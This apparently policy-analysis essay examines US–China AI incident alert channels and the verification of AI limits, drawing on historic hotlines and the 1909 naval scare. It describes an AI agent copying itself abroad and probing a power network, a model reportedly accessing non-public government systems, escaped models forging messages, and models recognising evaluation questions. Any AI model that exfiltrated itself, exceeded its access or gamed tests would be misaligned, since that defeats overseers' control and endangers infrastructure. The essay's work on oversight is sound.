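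Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the line in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote first, and the two sides exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying to investigate. Moscow might otherwise have thought they were joining the war. This was a good use of a hotline, because the explanation was true and Soviet ships in the area could watch what the aircraft did. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

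A message can also arrive intact but fail to persuade. In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to Moscow to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter publicly called the answer misleading.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened the next year. Their staff work day and night and mostly send routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests. Weekly use helps staff know that the link works and what a normal message looks like. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the link to cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election, but Russia continued to deny interfering.

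China's record is worse. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recalls that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The fighter pilot died, the damaged American aircraft landed on the island, and Chinese officials left the American embassy's calls unanswered for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused a call between the defence ministers because Washington had not created "a proper atmosphere".

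There are at least two explanations for this. Chinese officials may not be allowed to say anything until their leaders agree on a position, which can take hours or days. Beijing also withholds contact when it is angry, and some Chinese analysts argue that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. Authorizing a duty officer to answer would solve the first problem, but it would not help if the leadership had decided to stay silent.

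### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed to an official AI dialogue in San Francisco in November 2023, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The talks went badly partly because of who attended. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Washington treated the talks as a matter of national security and technology, while Beijing saw them more as a way to stabilize the overall relationship. No other official round followed for more than two years, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

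China and the United States agreed to try again to hold a dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but gave no date or agenda for the talks.

That spring, American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of an AI error. According to a CNN report of 18 September, recounted in an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, American analysts had used a chatbot to study the ship, and it wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapon parts bound for Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the analysts' report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon would not comment, and neither government has linked the case to the hotline. A hotline might not have helped, because American officers who believed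 the analysts' report would hardly have warned Beijing that they were about to search the ship.

Two days after the CNN report, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American side kept chip controls, Beijing's main complaint, off the agenda. The official Chinese account listed AI among the topics but left out the American proposal.

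Trump and Xi approved a channel in Washington later that week, and each government then published its own version. The White House version is in its fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China's foreign ministry set out the Chinese version in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
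|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two names probably mean the same thing, since Washington now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But an official could later argue that "SI incidents" means only accidents with the most advanced systems, and that the agreement doesn't cover an error like the one about the cargo ship.

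The governments also differ about where the talks should lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that they must not "drift toward global governance". Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue to jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

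Chinese negotiators seem to want fairly detailed rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the Chinese side of the talks. It lists the questions for November: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what to do when a government fails to report. The last question is surprising because Beijing itself has a history of not answering hotline calls.

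On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. A week later the governments had not announced a date for the session. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they had not said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert.

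Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication about AI safety risks, but does not mention the channel or a session of the dialogue. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

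There is no public sign that the November session took place. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described it as due that month. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen and counted that as the session. By 5 December outsiders could confirm only that the two leaders had talked about AI. Neither government had announced that the channel was working or named an office to run it.

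The military side is no further along. In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It is unclear which channel their officers would use if an AI system caused an incident at sea.

### Six choices, in order

Bessent's test for sending a message, a threat to national security, lets each government decide whether its own accident was serious enough to report. Huxiu's article identifies this as a main point of disagreement, with Beijing unwilling to let Washington define the term alone. A trigger that both sides can observe would be better. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Including unexplained incidents is valuable because it requires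 a government to report before its investigation is complete. An AI version could require a message whenever a system is running without permission on computers in the other country and its developer may have lost control of it.

EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the suggested rule would have required a message even with that finding.

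If the trigger is too sensitive, the hotline will fill with false alarms. Huxiu's article cites a British research centre that counted 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July, about ten a day. Suppose three of those were serious, and the screening process caught 90% of the serious cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. The hotline would then carry about 18 urgent alerts a month, and only about three would be for serious cases. The governments could avoid this by putting minor cases in a weekly list and saving urgent alerts for the rest.

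Economic officials have negotiated the channel so far. Bessent and He can reach their leaders quickly, but neither is likely to know how to respond to a runaway model. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, wants designated contact points and agreed emergency procedures. Each side could staff a technical desk around the clock and name a senior official to make political decisions. The desks should have matching expertise, to avoid repeating the mismatch at Geneva. Duty officers also need advance permission to acknowledge an alert and pass on basic facts.

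The sender of an alert should report what happened, where the system seems to be, whether it is still active and what help the sender wants, along with how sure the sender is and what it does not know. Anything that helps the recipient find an escaped model also helps it keep a copy, and an American developer's newest model would be valuable to a Chinese laboratory about three months behind. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. Network addresses would qualify, as would file fingerprints, which are short codes that identify a file without showing its contents. But the sender cannot stop the recipient from copying the model after finding it, and may delay the alert for that reason.

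The recipient needs a way to check that a message is real, because AI can imitate a minister's voice and an escaped model might try to send messages of its own. Text on a dedicated line is safer than a telephone call. Each message could also carry a single-use random code from a printed list held at both desks, so the encryption weaknesses found in 2026 would not matter. The codes would prove who sent a message, but the recipient would still not know whether its contents were true.

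The desk could have fifteen minutes to acknowledge an alert and two hours to send a first proper answer, followed by updates at fixed times even when there is no news. An acknowledgement should commit the government to nothing, so that staff can send it without a minister's approval. Hourly test messages, as on the 1963 hotline, would show whether a reply was missing because the line was broken.

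The developer will usually know about an escape before its government does, but Lim and Kok note that the plan leaves out the private sector. California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules on serious cybersecurity incidents generally require a report within hours. A desk in Washington cannot warn Beijing of an escape within two hours if the developer may legally wait two weeks to report it. American developers would have to be required to call the desk within about an hour of losing control of a model. They would also need some assurance that nobody could use the call against them in court, or their lawyers would advise them to wait. The alerts promised under the Paris Call might help, but neither government has signed it.

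### An escaped model, hour by hour

Suppose an American developer is testing an agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, and the agent copies itself to rented servers abroad. One copy reaches a data centre near Shanghai that also serves an electricity company. This would resemble the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

| Time | If the channel works | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The developer notices strange traffic and stops the test | Nobody is watching overnight |
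| Hour 1 | The developer calls the American desk | Its lawyers want to be certain first |
| Hour 2 | The desk warns Beijing of a probable accidental escape and says it is 70% sure | Officials argue over whether to reveal the location |
| Hour 2¼ | The Chinese desk acknowledges the alert | The officer on duty has no authority to reply |
| Hour 4 | Chinese engineers find the agent probing the electricity company's network and ask for file fingerprints | They suspect that the alert is a cover story |
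| Hour 6 | The American desk sends the fingerprints, and the data centre disconnects the servers | Someone saves a copy of the model |
| Hour 12 | The developer finds another copy in Singapore, and both desks warn the authorities there | One government blames the other in public |
| Hour 24 | The desks exchange written accounts and list what they still don't know | The accounts conflict |

If Beijing does not answer at hour 2¼, Washington cannot tell whether the desk is unstaffed, the leadership is still deciding, or someone has chosen to keep the model. Given what happened in 2001 and 2023, a missing reply is probably the most likely failure. The agreement should therefore specify what the sender may do after an hour without a reply, such as contacting the data centre directly.

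Silence from the sender could be more dangerous. Suppose Chinese analysts think 20 of every 100 such intrusions are deliberate attacks and 80 are accidents. Once a channel exists, they expect the Americans to send a warning in 90% of accidents and, as a cover story, in 50% of attacks.

| | Warning arrives | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| 80 accidents | 72 | 8 |
| 20 attacks | 10 | 10 |
| Share that are attacks | 12% | 56% |

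A hotline would create the expectation of a warning, so a late call from a nervous company could make Beijing think it was probably under attack. Without a hotline, Beijing would still put the chance of an attack at 20%. A government that sets up a hotline and then hesitates to use it may therefore be worse off than before, which is a reason to begin with a narrow trigger that both governments will obey.

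A false alarm would look the same as a real one for the first few hours. Five hours in, for example, the developer might discover that the strange traffic came from a contractor's backup and that the agent never left the developer's systems. The American desk would then withdraw the alert and suffer little beyond embarrassment. But if Beijing published the alert as proof of American recklessness, American officials would wait longer before sending the next one. The two governments could agree to keep alerts confidential for a fixed period and to treat withdrawn ones as normal.

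A warning that Beijing distrusts would bring suspicious questions at hour 4 instead of cooperation. In the table, the warning lowers the estimated chance of an attack only from 20% to 12%, because an attacker might send one too. If analysts thought an attacker would send a cover story 90% of the time, the warning would not change their estimate. The file fingerprints at hour 6 are much better evidence, because an attacker who sent accurate ones would help the defenders find and remove its own software. The American desk should therefore include some detail of this kind in its first message, even at some risk to the developer's secrets.

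Washington and Beijing could practise most of this before they agree on what counts as a major risk. Regular test messages and one drill a year with an invented incident would show whether anyone answers.

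## Verifying limits on AI without giving away secrets

Governments can answer each other's messages promptly and still not believe what they are told. In March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office, gave a roughly accurate forecast of the size of his fleet, but Britain kept building ships to counter a much larger one.

### The naval scare of 1909

Germany normally built its warships to a published timetable. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that shipyards already had orders for two battleships, although the contracts were not due until the following April. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, tried to confirm the report. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, one of its sources was Sir Trevor Dawson, a manager at the arms firm Vickers. A yard in Danzig refused to let Dawson in, so he walked out on the ice in front and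 saw that workers had already begun the keel of a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp, which made the German navy's heavy guns, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909. That was about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

British officials concluded that Germany would finish these ships early as well as start them early. They tried to work out how many dreadnoughts, the newest and most powerful warships, each country would have by the spring of 1912.

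| Dreadnoughts in spring 1912 | Number |
|---|---|
| Germany, if it kept to its timetable | 13 |
| Germany, if the reports of early building were true | 17 |
| Germany, in the worst case | 21 |
| Britain, before it ordered any more | 18 |
| Germany, in fact | 10 |

Britain ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908. During a noisy public campaign for eight, the cabinet settled on four for 1909 and four more if German pressure continued. Parliament approved all eight in July, as Sondhaus describes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*.

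The reports of early orders were true. At the end of March Tirpitz admitted that he had promised two contracts early, which he said was to get a better price. But the Admiralty overestimated how fast the German yards worked. Its head of intelligence thought they could finish such ships in little more than two years. They actually took 36 to 40 months, partly because the firms that made nearly all the navy's armour had a monopoly and often delivered late. Neither of the two ships entered service early.

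The Admiralty had known for years that Krupp and the shipyards were expanding. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that in the winter of 1907–8 he had seen no sign that Germany meant to build ahead of schedule (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1909). The expansion became frightening only when Germany's early orders suggested that it planned to use the added capacity.

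Seligmann finds that the Admiralty then gave each report the worst possible interpretation. He thinks it probably did so out of prudence, because Tirpitz had done something he had always denied doing, and the Admiralty no longer put much trust in his assurances. Tirpitz told a committee of the German parliament that there would be 13 ships, but Britain still built as if there might be 17. In February 1911 a member of Parliament asked why, and McKenna said a full answer would be too long for a reply to a question (Hansard, 1911).

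On 10 March 1909, at the height of the scare, Grey suggested easing it by letting each country's naval attaché inspect the warships the other was building. Germany refused. Sondhaus says that Tirpitz wanted to hide the size and quality of his latest designs, and that Germany was not worried about Britain counting the ships.

The two governments then spent years discussing a more modest exchange of information. Captain Hugh Watson, Britain's attaché in Berlin from August 1910, promoted the idea to every senior German official he met. The Foreign Office reprimanded him for meddling in politics and the Admiralty disowned him (Seligmann, *Pulling Away from the Precipice*, 2024). In April 1911 Grey told Parliament that the German chancellor had accepted the idea. He said an exchange might remove distrust and, "so far as" it did, would also reduce spending (Hansard, 1911). McKenna announced the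 next day that both countries had agreed in principle (Evening Post, *Germany and Britain*, 1911).

That summer's crisis over Morocco interrupted the talks. Churchill (1912), who by then ran the navy, suggested in a January letter to Grey that Britain wait until after the German elections to answer a German proposal. On 1 April he told Parliament that negotiations were still in progress, according to Hansard (1912). The talks produced no agreement before the war.

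According to Seligmann's *The Calm before the Storm* (2024), Tirpitz did later offer to let Captain Wilfred Henderson, the last British attaché before the war, inspect Germany's shipyards, but the Admiralty instructed Henderson not to inspect them. The Admiralty may have expected Germany to ask for the same access in return.

### How inspection can expose a state to attack

Tirpitz's objection is common. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why states sign so few arms control treaties when arms races waste so much money. Their answer, according to Katzke and Futerman, is that a state will accept a limit only if it can see that its rival is complying, but inspections thorough enough to show this may also reveal enough to threaten the rival's security. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency-security tradeoff*.

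Suppose a treaty would save each state 3 units, and neither will sign unless inspectors have at least a 50% chance of catching a cheat. Light inspection has a 20% chance and gives away secrets worth 1 unit. Thorough inspection has a 60% chance but gives away secrets worth 4 units. Light inspection catches too little, and thorough inspection gives away more than the treaty saves, so both states keep arming although both would prefer the treaty. They could sign if someone invented a method that had the same 60% chance but gave away secrets worth only 2 units.

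An AI inspector might learn things that a rival would want, such as a developer's model weights and training methods, or the locations of data centres that the rival could target. The risk to data centres matters more if governments seriously consider deterring each other by sabotage, because learning how a site is cooled and powered would also show an inspector how to disable it.

Katzke and Futerman apply the tradeoff to AI using later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that two features make a technology hard to control. Its military and civilian versions look alike, so inspectors have to look closely, and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close inspection reveals much else. Ordinary AI has both features, and Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty on it to succeed. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, since building it would need the very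 largest data centres and nobody yet depends on it. They suggest that states could protect most of their secrets by not training such systems in the same places that run military AI.

Their distinction looks less clear now than it did in December 2024. Frontier developers use their commercial models to write much of the code for the next ones, so a project aimed at superintelligence could look much like an ordinary company improving its products. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread a training run over many smaller sites or to train with far fewer chips.

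### What inspectors could check

The most detailed of the recent technical studies is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. They consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, because checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and even home computers. In their scheme a state would have to show four things:

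- it trained its declared models in the way it says it did
- those models pass the agreed tests
- its known data centres did nothing else
- it has no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips

*Finding the data centres and chips* is the part governments can already do best. Epoch AI estimated the size of Huawei's Horinger campus from satellite photographs alone, and intelligence agencies presumably see more. But a hidden site with the power of 4,000 H100 chips, only about a twentieth the size of Horinger, would still count as large in this scheme. Baker and colleagues suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical. That would be easier to police, but if negotiators measured it in H100s, it would leave out even Horinger.

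Sales records could give a first count of who owns how many chips. A trusted computer could check where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of that computer. The test works only if nobody can copy the chip's secret key, and it doesn't reveal what the chip is doing.

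*Checking a training run* is harder. The developer would declare what it had trained, and inspectors would compare the declaration with what the machines did. They could get the evidence in three ways.

Security features inside the chips could record traces of each job for confidential analysis. Some chips already have versions of these features, because customers want protection from hackers. Under a treaty, however, the features would also have to withstand the government that owns the chips. Each side would have to trust the other's supplier too, so American inspectors would have to rule out a back door in Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors would have to do the same for Nvidia's.

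Inspectors could instead attach devices to the cables between chips and check whether the traffic matches the declared job. Both sides could examine these devices beforehand. Some versions would fit existing data centres, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chips.

The remaining method resembles an audit. Inspectors estimate how much computing a data centre did from its metered power use. They repeat parts of the declared training on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same results. They also check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing they estimated.

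The audit's weak point is its margin of error. If a site has 100,000 chips and the estimate is accurate to within 5%, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips without anyone being able to prove it. That is enough for a large secret project, as Baker and colleagues define it. The meters have to become more accurate as data centres grow.

*Testing the models* through a rival's public product would miss its internal models, and a dishonest developer might recognize the inspector's questions and give safe answers. A better test would run the model itself on a machine that shows inspectors the results without letting them copy the weights. Inspectors would also have to confirm that it is the model the developer actually uses. Even then, somebody has to decide what score is safe, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate and unsolved problem.

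*Asking the staff* needs no new technology. Governments could set up protected channels for whistleblowers, interview employees, and recruit agents. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, there is an 87% chance that somebody does, compared with 18% if only 20 know. Both figures are probably too high, because a government that wanted to cheat would choose loyal people for a secret project and could threaten their families.

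| Method | Readiness in mid-2025 | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | In use | Little that rivals cannot already find out |
| Security features in chips | Some versions in use, but not yet secure enough for a treaty | Possibly everything the chips do |
| Devices on the cables | Needs development | Models, data and code, unless the device hides them |
| Power meters and repeated training | Needs development | The size and timing of projects, and parts of the training data |
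| Confidential model tests | Tests exist, but the confidential setting needs development | A model's abilities and weaknesses |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready | Whatever the staff know |

Baker and colleagues believe that a complete version of any one of their methods could eventually verify compliance on its own, and that using several would cover the gaps in each. But they expect that states could evade the technical methods until there is substantial progress. Encouragingly, they found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but most of those answers are still only proposals, and nobody has seriously tried to defeat them.

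The technical methods could also do more than a treaty needs. Some of the proposed hardware would enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. A government that controlled that mechanism could shut down its rival's AI, which is a stronger threat than most forms of sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also credit Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with the idea of using devices that monitor everything a chip does to confirm that every copy of a dangerous model stays encrypted and contained. That would make the kind of escape a hotline is meant for less likely.

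### How much a random inspection finds

Inspectors will rarely be able to visit every site. Suppose a state has declared 100 data centres and is cheating at five of them, and that inspectors always recognize a violation when they visit. If they choose 20 sites at random, the chance that they miss all five is:

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

They therefore catch at least one about 68% of the time. If they visit 40 sites, they do so about 93% of the time.

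Repeat inspections improve these odds. Four visits a year, each to a new random sample of 20 sites, would have about a 99% chance of catching a state that kept cheating at the same five sites. But a careful state would be harder to catch. If it put all its forbidden work in one site, a single round of 20 inspections would have only a 20% chance of finding it. The odds also depend on inspectors recognizing what they see. If they recognized only half of the violations, their chance of catching a state with five cheating sites in one round would fall from 68% to 41%.

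None of this helps with undeclared sites. Inspectors could visit all 100 declared sites and find nothing because the forbidden work is at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, so a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 93% of violations at declared sites but intelligence agencies would find only 30% of hidden sites, the state will build a hidden site, and its real chance of being caught is 30%. Money spent on more inspectors would then be wasted. A state could also split its violation, with some computing missing from declared sites and some at a small hidden one, so that neither part is large enough to notice.

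How good the system has to be depends on what cheating is worth. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification can be far from perfect, because states that fear a race to superintelligence gain so much from avoiding it. This is right if they would both rather hold back. It can be right even if one of them would rather win. Take a government that values joint restraint at 10 and racing alone at 12, so that no signal of restraint could sway it. If its rival catches it in time and races too, it gets only 1. If *d* is the chance of being caught, it should keep to the agreement when:

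12(1 − *d*) + *d* < 10, or *d* > 0.18

Even the 20 random inspections would deter the state, provided it had no hidden sites. If it believed that superintelligence would let it dominate everyone else, and so valued racing alone at 50, the chance of being caught would have to be above 82% to deter it. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage therefore makes verification much harder, whether or not the belief is true. Inspectors would also have to catch violations sooner as AI speeds up AI research, since a violation discovered after six months might have achieved its purpose after three.

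### Whether more information calms a rival

Accurate reports can cause alarm, as they did in 1909, though people who propose inspections usually assume the truth will be reassuring. If Germany had accepted Grey's proposal of 10 March, a British attaché might have gone to Danzig and seen the early keel, which would have confirmed the Admiralty's suspicion. Learning how slowly German firms delivered armour and how long ships took to finish would have calmed British officials, but an attaché would have had to keep going back for months to find that out.

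More generally, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who modeled technology races, suggest that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous under some conditions. For example, a government might be ahead in AI but not know whether its rival is one month behind or eleven, and think the two equally likely. It would run a safety test before releasing a new system only if its expected lead were longer than the test.

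| Length of the test | Without inspection (expected lead 6 months) | Inspection shows a lead of 1 month | Inspection shows a lead of 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Runs the test | Skips it | Runs it |
| 8 months | Skips it | Skips it | Runs it |

With the longer test, inspection can only help, but with the shorter test it can only do harm, because the government was going to be careful anyway and may now find a reason not to be. The effect of inspection therefore depends on what the government would have done without it, as well as on how close the race turns out to be.

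Hatz describes another model of an AI race, by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can even raise the risk, because each side feels able to release less mature systems sooner. Hatz also reports Jeffrey Ding's finding, from the history of nuclear cooperation, that sharing a more complex safety technology requires more trust, because explaining it may expose something sensitive. For example, a simple lock is easier to share than one that depends on how the weapon works.

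These models and few historical cases don't show that ignorance is safer in the AI race of 2026. American and Chinese officials can compare their countries' models by their public scores, so much of the dangerous information is already public. But the models and cases are a reason to design inspections that establish only whether a state has trained anything above the limit. A rival that also learned how good the state's newest model was would know how much time it had. Confidential methods that protect a developer's secrets would therefore also protect the agreement from some of the effects of disclosing them.

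### Limits that could be verified now

A cap on the size of data centres is the easiest limit to verify with existing methods. Construction on that scale is visible from space, and Katzke and Futerman note that monitoring it reveals only what rivals can already see. Agreeing on the size of the cap would be politically difficult. A cap at the size of today's largest sites would preserve the American lead, and Beijing could object to it as Moscow did to the Baruch Plan. A cap near the size of Horinger would require American companies to dismantle what they have built.

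Another option is to choose rules that many employees would notice being broken. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes would suit security practices that plainly affect most employees' daily work. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones is one such rule, because many of its engineers would know if the company ignored it. If Washington and Beijing both required such a delay, staff reports might be enough to check compliance in the United States. They would be much less reliable in China, where employees would risk far more by talking to a foreign government.

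Governments would need the methods still in development to verify a limit on the computing used in a single training run, a ban on training with particular data, or a promise that every large model had passed a test before release. The November understanding on human control of weapons would be even harder to verify, because a small model can be enough to choose targets, and observing a missile battery from outside doesn't reveal how carefully an officer read the recommendation before approving it.

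*Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I* (Maurer, 1997) argues that Britain and Germany wanted incompatible things. British leaders wanted to remove the threat from the German fleet, and German leaders wanted a powerful one. If so, better verification methods would not have rescued the naval talks. Inspectors could have told the British exactly how many ships Tirpitz had, but not persuaded him to build fewer. On this reading, which is close to Fischer's view of Germany in 1914, verification cannot bring about an agreement, though accurate counts would still have kept Britain from building ships to match German ones that did not exist. Similarly, if either Washington or Beijing prefers an AI race to any limit it could realistically get, better verification using chips and power meters will not change its mind.

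Verification would also not have helped if Levy and Zagare are right that Germany's mistake was to underestimate its opponents' willingness to fight. Bethmann Hollweg could have had a perfect count of British soldiers and battleships and still expected Britain to stay neutral. Inspection would have helped most if frightened governments were instead exaggerating each other's plans, but it would have had to start early enough to allow a second visit after a surprising discovery.
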